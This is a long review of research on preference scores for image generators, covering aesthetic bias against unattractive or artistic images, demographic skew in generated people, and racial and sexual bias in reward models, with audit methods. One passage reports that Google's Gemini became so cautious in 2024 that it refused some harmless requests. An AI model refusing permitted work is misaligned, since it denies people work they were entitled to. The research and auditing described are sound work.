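| FLUX.1-dev | 56.0% | PrefFlux | 59.7% |
| SDXL | 71.7% | Playground | 58.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | The same, trained on PickScore | 68.7% |

DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1-dev trained by reinforcement learning. On almost two prompts in three, asking it for blur or darkness produced an image no closer to the request than the one it made without being asked. DanceFlux also had the lowest result of the ten generators on BLIP, the second check. It had similar trouble with angry faces, which BLIP rated at 0.27, compared with 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev. Its happy faces were rated higher than FLUX.1-dev's, at 0.61 compared with 0.50.

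The PickScore version of Stable Diffusion is an exception. Its success rate fell by only two points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.57). The images it made from the rewritten captions averaged 10.7 on HPSv3 when scored against the original captions, up from 6.5 before the training. The generator moved in the requested direction about as often as before, but its images became more conventionally attractive. An evaluator who recorded only successes would miss that change.

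Preference training doesn't always do damage. FLUX.1 Krea also went through it, yet had the highest success rate in the FLUX family, 78.3%. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because it started from a version of FLUX without earlier aesthetic training, or because its own training was lighter. Nano Banana succeeded on 99.0% of the prompts.

The researchers tested whether the weaker generators had just never learned what such images look like. They gave DanceFlux and Krea a finished Nano Banana image that already had the requested flaws, together with the rewritten caption, and asked for a new version. Even with this example, both models made the image more conventional. DanceFlux did so more, raising the HPSv3 score by 3.1 points, compared with 2.2 for Krea.

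The same tendency can change what an image expresses. For prompts about war, pollution, censorship and inequality, Guo and colleagues report that DanceFlux produced polished images in which the criticism was weaker than in Krea's. HPSv3 scored the DanceFlux image higher in all 20 pairs they tested. They published the images but declined to measure how critical each one is, because they considered such a measure too subjective, so readers have to judge the loss of meaning for themselves.

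### Scores for real artworks

Guo and colleagues also scored well-known paintings, using factual captions written by a language model. Munch's *The Scream* got 5.23 on HPSv3 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* got 1.73. Nano Banana's images for the original COCO captions averaged 12.1 (standard deviation 2.98), so the Munch is 2.3 standard deviations below that average and the Matisse 3.5. A landscape from LAPIS, a research collection of artworks, got −4.28. On average, some reward models scored about 10,000 LAPIS works lower than images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4.

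These numbers are striking, but they are weaker evidence than the paired tests because preference scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. The gap between a 5 for *The Scream* and a 12 for a photograph of a kitchen may partly reflect their captions. A fairer test would compare the painting with a generated image under the same caption.

The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores prompts, so it doesn't have this problem. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran it on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt and 249,351 from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. In WikiArt, 35% of the landscapes scored at least 6, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, 208 scored at least 6.5, a common cutoff for "high-quality" training images, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

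At the museum, none of the 6,191 works in the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored 6 or higher, compared with 21% of the European paintings. Taylor and colleagues note that the predictor seems to favor flat, figurative pictures, which would put sculpture and other objects from any region at a disadvantage. They also found that the ratings behind the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. A developer who filters training images with this score applies those people's taste, and the generator may then be trained on few examples of the styles they disliked.

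### Objections to the test

Defenders of aesthetic training can argue that most people who type "a cat" want an attractive cat, so pleasing defaults serve them well. Guo and colleagues see no conflict between such defaults and following instructions, because a default should only settle what the prompt leaves open. Nano Banana's results support this view. Its images for ordinary captions averaged 12.1 on HPSv3, and it still produced ugly images on request almost every time. A developer can therefore offer pleasing defaults without overriding explicit instructions.

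Blur and noise can be defects, but photographers also blur images on purpose. A reward model that is given the prompt therefore shouldn't penalize either one when the user asked for it. The success rates measure whether a generator can comply with such requests. Finding out how many users are affected requires a sample of real requests, since users may seldom ask for extreme blur, noise and chaos in a single image.

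The objection that paintings lie outside the scores' training data is harder to answer. Guo and colleagues reply that modern generators can imitate these styles, that failing to recognize important art is itself a bias, and that a low reward, whatever its cause, will make a generator less likely to produce such images. The first point is right and makes the test relevant. The last holds only if the score also ranks the painting below other images for the same prompt, because the kind of training described earlier compares images within a prompt. The scores for paintings don't show this, but the tests with rewritten captions do show it for many unattractive images.

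The reference answers also came from a language model, which could have its own biases. When Guo and colleagues put the same question to GPT-5, it agreed with the reference answers on 85.3% of pairs. BLIP, a very different kind of model, agreed on 96.5%. This agreement is enough to trust the large gap between BLIP and HPSv3, but not to rank generators a few points apart, such as PrefFlux and FLUX.1-dev. An evaluator who wants to rank those should have people label a sample.

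### Attractive faces

General taste also affects how generators draw people. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) describes an experiment on faces edited to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, then scored with the caption "a photo of a face". Making a face more attractive tended to raise its score on models trained on preferences. CLIP, which many of these models derive from, didn't show this pattern, so the preference training probably causes it.

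Some developers reward attractiveness deliberately. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate reward for portraits, where the model's developers consider facial attractiveness and correct anatomy critical. They also treat prompt fidelity as the most basic requirement and add the aesthetic reward after it. That order is sensible, but a user who asks for "a man with a tired, asymmetrical face" depends on the fidelity reward outweighing the portrait and aesthetic rewards.

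It is less clear whether generators ignore requests for unflattering features. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,496 prompts with flattering, unflattering or neutral descriptions, such as "bright" or "bloodshot" eyes. They ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, an open generator from the company Freepik, and had people rate how well 1,200 of the images matched their prompts. The researchers expected the generators to follow unflattering descriptions less closely, but overall the ratings didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of description (adjusted p = 0.15), although the effect varied with the gender in the prompt. A reward model's bias towards beauty therefore doesn't prove that a generator has the same bias, but it is a reason to test for it.

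### Majority taste and the user's control

Suppose 90% of people prefer a bright image and 10% a dark one. A generator that always makes bright images satisfies the 90%, and it can't raise its preference score by serving the rest. Guo and colleagues object that this takes a decision away from the user. They also predict a feedback loop in which users get used to polished images and judge later images by that standard, and their preferences are then used to train the next generator. The loop is plausible, but their experiments test models and don't measure whether people's taste changes.

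*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, extends the argument to art history, claiming that a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have marked down Manet's *Olympia*, and that every movement that overturned an established style was rejected at first. Even if that is true, most rejected pictures don't start a movement, so a low score is not a sign of originality. The argument is a reason for developers to let users depart from majority taste, not to reward unpopular images.

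One way to do so is to fit a score to each user. *Personalize at Test Time* reduces about 512 visual attributes, such as color palette and mood, to 50 dimensions and learns how much weight each user gives to each:

personal score = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀

Here s₁ to s₅₀ are the image's scores on the 50 dimensions, and the weights λ are estimated from the user's past choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. For users with 31 to 60 recorded choices, this method correctly predicted 77.1% of new choices. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) instead writes out the likely reasons for a user's past choices in plain language and uses them to judge new images. An advantage of written reasons is that a user could read and correct them.

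Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, tested whether people like the results. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, trained a personal score, and had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts to raise it. In 7,650 comparisons, images optimized for the viewer's own taste had an Elo rating of 1065, images optimized for someone else's taste 1038, and the original images 1016. Images optimized for HPSv3 had a rating of 959, so people would choose them over the originals only 42% of the time.

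The part of the benefit that comes from personalization is modest. Images tailored to the user led images tailored to someone else by 27 points, which corresponds to winning 54% of comparisons. When two users have opposite preferences about a pair of images, a single score for everyone can predict only half of their choices. The personalized score predicted 61% of these choices for users whose ratings it had trained on and 55% for new users.

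A personal score can also override a request. One of the prompts that Maerten and colleagues optimized asked for giant rocks floating in a sea of clouds, "inspired by surrealist art". Optimizing for their score moved the images away from a stylized look and towards photographic realism, which they count as a strength because people tend to prefer it. But the user asked for surrealist art, and someone who usually likes realistic pictures may still want a surreal one. An evaluator should therefore test a personal score with the same kind of unattractive requests, choosing features that the user normally dislikes.

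## Checking who is depicted when the prompt does not say

A generator can follow every prompt and still draw nearly all doctors as white men. To detect this, an evaluator writes underspecified prompts, generates many images for each, labels the people in them and summarizes the labels. Choices at each step can change the result.

### Prompts, images and labels

Most audits use occupations as prompts because employment figures provide a baseline for the images. But stereotypes also affect other subjects. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a program that looks for prompts with one-sided results. Images of a person playing music mostly showed men, while adding pink, a child or reading to a scene tended to produce images of women. Because this kind of search looks for the worst cases, it is good at finding bias but can't show how common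 it is. To get a fair average, an evaluator should choose the prompts before generating any images.

Twenty images per prompt are enough to detect a strong skew but not to measure it precisely. If a generator draws women half the time, their share in a set of 20 will fall between 30% and 70% about 19 times in 20. With 100 images the range narrows to 40–60%, and with 400 to 45–55%.

The labels record how people look to the labeler, since an invented person has no identity to check. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used DeepFace, a free program that estimates gender, race and age from faces. One of them labeled 50 images by hand and agreed with the program about gender in 48. This is reassuring about the overall average, but the study covered 80 combinations of job and generator, so at least 30 combinations had no image in the check. Gupta and Brown also used a setting that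 makes DeepFace return a label even when it finds no face, so some labels may describe a helmet or the back of a head.

A classifier can also make more mistakes with one group than another. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, cites a 2018 audit in which Buolamwini and Gebru found commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong about more than 30% of darker-skinned women. An evaluator should therefore compare the classifier's labels with human labels separately for each group.

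Measuring skin tone avoids some disputes about racial categories, but generators often add warm light, which changes the color of a face. Balestri's program estimates the color of the light from the brightest parts of the background and corrects for it. It then isolates the facial skin, finds the dominant color, and matches it to the nearest tone on a reference scale, such as the ten-step Monk scale. Blush and other makeup can still lead the program to classify a face as darker than it is.

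### Mixed results and entropy

Two measures summarize the labels. One is the share of prompts with mixed results, meaning prompts whose images show more than one gender, or more than one value of whatever attribute the evaluator is testing. It is easy to understand but crude, because 19 men and one woman count the same as ten of each. It also rises with the number of images. If each image has a probability q of showing a woman, the chance that n images include both genders is:

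chance of a mixed result = 1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

A generator that draws women 5% of the time produces both men and women in 64% of sets of 20 images and 99% of sets of 100. Two audits that measure how often sets are mixed are therefore comparable only if they made the same number of images per prompt.

The other measure is normalized Shannon entropy, which shows how evenly the images are spread over K categories with shares p₁ to p_K:

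entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

An empty category contributes 0. Entropy is 0 if everyone falls into one category and 1 if all categories have equal shares. For 20 images and two genders, entropy is 0.29 for a 19–1 split, 0.81 for a 15–5 split and 1 for a 10–10 split. It is the same whether the 19 are men or women, so a report also needs to give the shares.

The result also depends on whether the evaluator calculates entropy for each prompt and averages, or first pools all the images. Suppose a generator draws every construction worker as a man and every nurse as a woman:

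| Images | Men | Women | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A construction worker" | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| "A nurse" | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Both prompts pooled | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The average over the two prompts is 0, the worst possible result, but pooling them gives a perfect 1 and so hides the kind of stereotype the evaluator is looking for.

### OpenAI's results for GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published when image generation was added to GPT-4o, reports both measures. OpenAI used prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and generated 20 images per prompt. The last column below is the entropy of the pooled shares, calculated from the card's percentages.

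| Attribute | Generator | Largest group | Prompts with mixed results | Reported entropy | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | DALL-E 3 | 86% men | 35% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Gender | GPT-4o | 79% men | 46% | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Race | DALL-E 3 | 90% white | 52% | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Race | GPT-4o | 67% white | 85% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Skin tone | DALL-E 3 | 90% light | 61% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Skin tone | GPT-4o | 59% light | 96% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

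GPT-4o did better than its predecessor, DALL-E 3, on every measure, but its 79–21 gender split understates the problem. A 79–21 split has an entropy of 0.74, far above the reported 0.27. OpenAI doesn't say how it combined the prompts, but it describes computing the shares for images made from the same prompt, so 0.27 is presumably an average over prompts. That average would be close to 0.74 if every prompt gave 79% men, and 0 if 79% of prompts gave only men and the rest only women. The reported 0.27 is closer to the second case.

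The share of prompts that produced both genders supports this reading without any assumption about averaging. If every prompt gave 79% men, about 99% of prompts would show both genders in 20 images. Only 46% did, so for the other 54%, all 20 people appeared to be the same gender. Those prompts have an entropy of 0, so the mixed prompts must average about 0.59 to bring the overall average to 0.27. An entropy of 0.59 corresponds to roughly a 17–3 split, so even the mixed prompts were usually lopsided.

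For race and skin tone, the reported entropy is much closer to the pooled figure. GPT-4o drew too many white people fairly consistently across prompts, whereas the gender it drew depended heavily on what the person was doing. More varied training images of people in general could help with race, but correcting gender may require more images of female construction workers and male nurses.

OpenAI also tested prompts for groups, such as "three construction workers". GPT-4o's groups were 56% men, every prompt gave mixed results, and the entropy was 0.95. Mixed results are much easier to get with groups, because twenty images of three people contain 60 people. The generator may also be better at varying the people within an image than from one image to the next. Good results for groups don't help a user who asks for one doctor, so an evaluator should report the two kinds of prompt separately.

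### When the prompt or history settles the matter

A generator can also add variety where there shouldn't be any. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for images of America's founding fathers and of German soldiers in 1943, and some of the images showed women and people of several races in those roles. Google soon stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior Google executive, said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

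OpenAI tests for this error with prompts such as "The founding fathers", where the wording or history determines who should be depicted. The people in the images had the expected attributes 92% of the time for DALL-E 3 and 97% for GPT-4o. The ideal entropy on these prompts is 0, whereas evaluators want high entropy for "a doctor". If the user explicitly asks for a female founding father, OpenAI wants the model to comply even though the image is inaccurate.

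A test made up only of prompts like "The founding fathers" would be too easy, since a generator that always drew white men would get 100%. The test should include prompts whose right answer differs from the generator's usual one, such as the court of the medieval Mali Empire or a march of British suffragettes. It also helps to include prompts where the historical facts make some attributes likely but not certain. Most surgeons in Boston in 1950 were men, but a few were women, so a set of 20 images should not show all men or an even split. OpenAI's test omits such cases because it covers only settings where everyone should have the same attributes.

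An evaluator should set a minimum on both tests. Otherwise a developer can improve one result by making the other worse, as Google did.

### Equal shares, labor statistics or the user's locality

Entropy measures distance from equal shares, but equal shares are only one possible target. OpenAI says its data doesn't imply that any one balance is correct. The main argument for equal shares is that they treat no group as the default. For gender, they are also close to the shares in the overall population. For race, the target depends heavily on the choice of categories. OpenAI uses seven, including East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian, so an entropy of 1 would mean that these three groups made up 43% of the people. Merging them into a single Asian category would lower that target to 20%.

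Using labor statistics avoids misrepresenting a profession, but the statistical categories often don't match the words in a prompt. Gupta and Brown used US figures in which women are 48% of scientists, but that category combines physicists (about 20% women) with psychologists (about 75%). Their figure for cleaners, 46% women, combines janitors (29%) with maids and housekeepers (89%). The generator could be accurate for one of the jobs in a category and far off for the other.

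A third possibility is to match the user's surroundings, which OpenAI describes as its eventual goal for underspecified prompts. Someone in Lagos who needs a picture of a local doctor shouldn't have to specify that the doctor is Nigerian. However, the service has to know or guess where the user is, and the user may be illustrating a story set elsewhere. An evaluator can test whether a service adapts by running the same prompts from accounts in several countries and comparing the shares.

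Gupta and Brown's results show how much the target matters. They made 8,000 images with four generations of Stable Diffusion, using prompts for 10 historically male and 10 historically female occupations, each worded five ways.

| Generator | Men | Average distance from an equal split (points) | Women's share minus US workforce share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | −27.1 |
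| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | −27.6 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | −31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | −20.4 |

The best generator depends on whether the target is the actual workforce or equal shares of women and men. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is closest to the workforce, but it is no closer to equal shares than version 1.5. It drew more women in jobs that women mostly hold, and drawing mostly women is as far from an equal split as drawing mostly men. SDXL does worst on both targets, although the researchers ran it at half its intended resolution, which may have affected the images.

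The last column can mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the US figures, women's average share across the 20 occupations is almost exactly 50%. A generator that drew equal numbers of men and women in every job would therefore have an average gap of about zero, even though it missed the true share by 31 points in a typical job. To measure accuracy, an evaluator should drop the minus signs before averaging.

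The four generators drew scientists as women only 1–18% of the time, which is bad by any standard because it is below even the share of women among physicists. Other results need checking first. DeepFace labeled 52–70% of the generated hair stylists as men, although 92% of US hair stylists are women. A few hundred human labels would show whether the generators really reversed the stereotype or DeepFace mislabeled the images.

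### Audits of newer generators

Balestri tested two commercial generators in January 2026 with four phrases that most people would consider interchangeable. Each generator made 400 photorealistic images per phrase, and DeepFace labeled the faces.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "A human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "An individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "A person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
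| "Someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

Pooling both generators' results gives 38.5% men, which suggests a mild imbalance but describes neither generator. Pooling GPT Image 1.5's results across prompts also hides how skewed they are within individual prompts. Its overall split has an entropy of 0.87, but the average over the four prompts is 0.56. An evaluator who tested only "someone" would have concluded that the generator favors women.

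The prompt "A human being" also shows the weakness of counting mixed results. GPT Image 1.5 drew three women in 400 images, so its result counts as mixed. A set of 20 images would show only men about 86% of the time.

DeepFace labeled about 96% of the people from each generator as white, and it labeled no one in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian. Balestri suggests that Gemini might depict so many women because an earlier male bias was overcorrected. The images can't confirm this, and the racial results count somewhat against it, because a general effort to diversify people should have changed race as well.

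Open generators also differ in the direction of their bias. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compares six of them on hospital jobs. All six drew only women as nurses and mostly men as surgeons. Beyond that, Qwen-Image and SDXL drew mostly men, while FLUX.1-dev drew mostly women in most roles. Prompt wording barely affected Qwen-Image but strongly affected FLUX.1-dev, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

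Gupta and Brown also report that newer generators are more sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of the share of men across their five wordings rose from 9.6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Part of this variation is probably chance, since they made only 20 images per wording. With that few images, a generator that drew men 75% of the time whatever the wording would still have a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

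Outside audits matter more now because OpenAI's recent reports contain less on this subject. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) give results for sexual, violent and other forbidden images, but none for the gender, race or skin tone of the people depicted. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the next version in November and reported that people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's index of safety reports, *Deployment safety*, says the 2.6 card covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. It doesn't mention demographics, but the description is only one sentence long.

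The GPT-4o addendum quotes only a few of its prompts, so outsiders can't repeat its test exactly on a newer model. They can write their own prompts and run them on both an old and a new generator to see at least the direction of change.

### Cultures and disabilities

Stereotypes can also appear when the prompt names a group, because the prompt still doesn't say what members of that group look like or do. Measuring the shares of men and women does little to detect these stereotypes. For example, a generator could draw Mexican men and women equally often but put all of them in sombreros.

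Balestri cites a 2023 study by Ghosh and Caliskan, which found that Stable Diffusion's images of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men, and that the model sexualized women from non-Western regions and made them look alike. An evaluator can test for this by requesting images of people of a given nationality in ordinary settings, such as an office or a kitchen, and counting how often the same clothes, objects and backgrounds recur. People from that country should then judge which repeated details are stereotypes, because an outsider may not know what an ordinary kitchen there looks like.

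In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) ran a large test of this kind for disability. They wrote 352 prompts, from "Photo of a disabled Person" to specific impairments, activities and places, and made 20 images for each with 17 generators. They cropped out the people, sorted the crops into ten groups of similar images, and had a model caption them. For every generator, prompts about disabled or mobility-impaired people mostly produced images with wheelchairs. Blindfolds were common in images of blind people.

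The people in the images were also unusually old. Across the seven descriptions of disability, older white women appeared on average 8 times as often as in images for prompts that didn't mention disability, and 20 times as often for "mobility impaired". These multiples are uncertain because older women may have been rare in the comparison images, in which case a small change in their share would greatly change the ratio. Older people are also more likely to be disabled in reality, so showing each age group equally often would be a poor target.

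Lichtenberg and colleagues used CLIP to measure how warm and competent the people looked, and those in the wheelchair images scored lower on both. CLIP may itself associate wheelchairs with incompetence, so the lower scores could come from its bias, the generators' bias or both. Disabled people didn't rate any of these images, but they did rate images in an earlier survey, described in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026). That survey found that generators often showed disabled people as sad or lonely and sometimes made the equipment more prominent than the person.

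Disability prevalence figures could serve as a benchmark here, as labor statistics do for occupations, but matching them would create a new problem. Among US adults, cognitive impairments are slightly more common than mobility impairments (13.8% compared with 12.2%). A generator that matched these figures would often depict "a disabled person" with no visible disability, and a judge checking the image against the prompt would mark it as wrong. Automatic measures of prompt match may therefore favor the stereotype of a wheelchair user. In the study by Lichtenberg and colleagues, the two groups of images dominated by wheelchairs had the highest CLIPScores, 0.24 and 0.22, compared with 0.16–0.20 for the other eight. Those groups came from different mixes of prompts, so a fairer comparison would score images with and without a wheelchair under the same prompt. If the gap remained, a developer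 who kept only the highest-scoring images would end up with even more wheelchairs.

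## Checking preference scores for racial and sexual bias

It makes sense to test a preference score for bias before training an image generator on it. If the score favors images of white men, training on it may make the generator draw more white men. An audit of the generator before training can't detect this, and an audit afterwards comes when the developer has already paid for the training. Many teams also use the same few scores, so a bias in one can spread to many generators.

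To test preference scores for bias, Abdel Magid and colleagues raised the scores of generated images and recorded how the people in them changed. They also scored sets of similar images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender.

### Raising a score by adjusting the noise

The first test uses ReNO, a method similar to DOODL that repeatedly adjusts the starting noise:

new ε = ε + η × ∇[K(ε) + λ × R(G(ε, p), p)]

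Here ε is the noise, G(ε, p) is the image the generator makes from ε and the prompt p, and R is the score. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the noise raises the bracketed sum fastest, and η sets the step size. K penalizes noise unlike what the generator normally receives, and λ is the weight of the score. The researchers took 100 steps per image, using three generators that turn noise into an image in a single pass.

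The test for sexual content used prompts for full-body photos that named the person's gender and, in most cases, a race and an everyday activity such as holding a book. A classifier graded each image as neutral, low, medium or high, and anything above neutral counted as sexual. Raising PickScore increased the share of sexual images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. These figures appear in the paper as "19%" and "7%", but each is the share of sexual images after the adjustment minus the share before it. If 10% of the images of women were sexual at the start, 29% would be at the end.

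Because the classifier might flag a woman's body more readily than a man's, the researchers also measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, not counting the face as bare. That share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore caused the largest increases on both measures, but ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor produced a similar gender gap in sexual images with one generator, SD-Turbo.

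None of the prompts asked for nudity, so either bare skin itself raised the score or something that accompanied it did, such as a particular style of photography. A developer who optimizes for the score gets nudity in both cases.

### Images of people who became white

The second experiment used prompts that left race and gender open, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators rarely draw some groups for such prompts, so the researchers searched for noise that would produce them. To get a Black female doctor, they first made three reference images with a prompt that named her race and gender. They then adjusted random noise for 200 steps to make a prompt for a female doctor give a similar image, and for 200 more steps using the prompt that left out both race and gender. Starting from that noise, they raised each preference score and checked whether the doctor's apparent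 race changed.

Raising the images' HPSv2 scores turned 89.2% of the images of non-white people into images of white people. The figure was 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images that started out showing white people nearly always still did. Raising ImageReward scores also turned more than 39% of the images of women into images of men, and raising CLIP scores did the same to more than 26%.

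These percentages probably overstate the scores' influence. The search found unusual noise, and almost any further change to that noise could make the generator go back to drawing the people it usually draws.

The researchers also ran the adjustment in reverse, with λ set to −1, so that each step lowered the score. The people in the non-white images then mostly kept their race, and with HPSv2 and ImageReward more of the other images changed to show Black people. If the generator's habits were the only cause, lowering the score should also have made the people white. The reversed runs are good evidence that the scores affect race, though lowering a score might also darken the whole picture, which could change how a classifier labels the person.

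The reversed runs don't show how much of the 89.2% is due to HPSv2. A run with λ set to 0 would help, because it keeps the penalty K and removes the score. If, for example, 30% of the images turned white in that run and 85% did when the score was raised, the score would account for about 55 points.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used a measure of fine detail in an image, computed without any data about people, as a neutral baseline. If optimizing this measure also turned people white, the preference score could not be the only cause. But the main text says the baseline rewards fine detail, while the formula in the appendix rewards smooth images. This matters because smoothing could change the texture of hair or the shading of skin. The researchers acknowledge that even this baseline may favor some visual features. Optimizing it may also change the noise less than optimizing HPSv2 does, in which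 case subtracting its result from 89.2% would not isolate the effect of HPSv2.

The comparison between scores is uncertain for a similar reason. The researchers used ReNO's default weights, which are 5 for HPSv2, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP. These weights allow for the scores' different scales but don't guarantee that each score influences the optimization equally, so CLIP's lower figure may partly reflect a weaker influence.

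The experiment also relies too heavily on CLIP. One version of it guided the search for the starting noise, and another assigned each person's race by comparing the image with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender. CLIP is also one of the scores tested, and HPSv2 is based on it. Raising either score could therefore change an image in ways that affect CLIP's label more than a person's. ImageReward is based on BLIP instead, and raising it still changed the race label to white in 76.1% of the images, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Having people label a few hundred images before and after the adjustment would show how much of the change they also see.

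### Scores for matched images

For the second test, the researchers took three existing collections of matched images. One of them, CausalFace, contains computer-generated portraits that vary in race, gender, age and pose. They rescaled each score to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then fitted this regression for each prompt:

score ≈ β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

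The coefficient β₂ is the gap in average score between images of women and images of men. If images of women average 0.3 for "a photo of a nurse" and images of men average −0.3, the gap is 0.6 standard deviations. Race has several values, so β₁ stands for several gaps, each comparing one group with a reference group. β₃ shows whether the gender gap differs by race. If a score measured only quality and the images were equally good, all three would be close to zero.

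Prompts that named occupations produced the strongest effects. The gender gaps were linked to women's actual share of each job, but not symmetrically. Men's faces scored higher even in many jobs held mostly by women, while women's faces did not score higher in jobs held mostly by men. The effects were weaker in a collection whose images show uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because the scores depended on more than the face.

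HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". This looks like a general advantage for images of white people. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows what the prompt describes. It ranked images of white people above images of Black people for flattering descriptions and below them for unflattering ones, which is closer to a stereotype about character. An audit that used only flattering prompts could not tell these two biases apart.

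The images are imperfectly matched, since some differ in earrings, facial hair or background. Editing can also leave traces that lower a score. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested four scores, including PickScore and HPSv2, by changing the pixels of an image. It attributes the lower scores of altered images to a preference for the original pixel values, not for a skin tone. If an audit compares original images of one group with edited images of another, the auditor could mistake this penalty for racial bias.

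Several preference scores reward attractiveness, which could also explain the racial rankings. But *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* found this bias weaker in ImageReward, which has one of the clearest rankings here.

Neither problem easily explains the results for occupations. In CausalFace, the same faces receive scores for every job. A badly edited or unattractive face should score lower for both "nurse" and "handyman", so it can't by itself make women score higher for one job and men for the other. The racial rankings are weaker evidence because one group scores higher across nearly all prompts, which either problem could explain.

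An evaluator can use a simpler test to find out how a score will affect a particular generator. The evaluator generates 16 images for each of 400 underspecified prompts, labels the people in all of them, and compares the whole set with the highest-scoring image for each prompt. If women appear in 20% of all the images, selecting by a score unrelated to gender would yield about 80 women in 400, give or take 16. A result of 50 would mean that selecting by this score reduces the number of women. This test needs no edited images and no search for unusual noise. It can't show whether the score is biased against images of women or the generator draws women badly, but the developer would end up with fewer women either way.

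### Sexual images in the training data

PickScore's tendency towards nudity may come from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset it was trained on. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) drew ten random samples of 1,000 entries and ran an object detector on the images users preferred. They found pornography, sexualized images of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material. Many of the prompts had no sexual content. The prompt "Japanese redhead woman", for example, had produced an image of a naked person.

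Kirstain and colleagues had filtered the data with a list of forbidden words and warned that some explicit content might remain. A filter on prompts can't catch a sexual image generated from an ordinary prompt. After Magid and colleagues reported the entries they found, the dataset's creators took it offline. Researchers continued to train on the second edition. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) used that edition to keep its results comparable with earlier work, but took the prompts for its user study from HPDv2 to limit participants' exposure to explicit content.

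Researchers could test directly whether the data favor nudity by taking pairs with one naked and one clothed person for the same prompt and counting how often users chose the naked one. Pairs in which both images show a naked person can't reveal a preference for nudity. The 2024 audit looked only at preferred images, and sexual images among those don't prove that the data favor nudity.

Results from fine-tuning suggest a link. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and on HPSv2. They saw more sexual images after training on PickScore, even for innocent prompts, but gave no rates. They attribute this to the explicit prompts in Pick-a-Pic. A language model had cleaned up the prompts behind HPSv2, which also made them less sexual, but this evidently did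 not prevent the racial effects described above.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) does give rates, and the increases are much smaller than 19 points. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced explicit images for 4.4% of a set of Pick-a-Pic prompts. After training on the dataset's recorded choices, the rate was 5.4% with one method and 5.8% with another. These methods learn from the choices directly and don't use PickScore, and the rates aren't split by gender, so the average could hide a larger effect on images of women. Still, the results are a reason not to use the noise experiment to predict the effects of fine-tuning, because ReNO applies much more concentrated pressure, pushing each image towards a higher score for 100 steps.

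Cleaning the preference data may help. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) shows harmful images from a generator trained on all of Pick-a-Pic v2. In its proposed fix, a language model grades each prompt from 0 to 10 for clarity and harmlessness. Keeping only the pairs with the largest gaps in PickScore, a common way to remove noisy choices, lowered the average grade from 6.8 to 5.7. Selecting pairs by both gap and grade raised it to 7.8. A developer who filters only for clear preferences may therefore get worse prompts. But the method grades prompts, not images, so it would keep a naked picture made from a harmless prompt.

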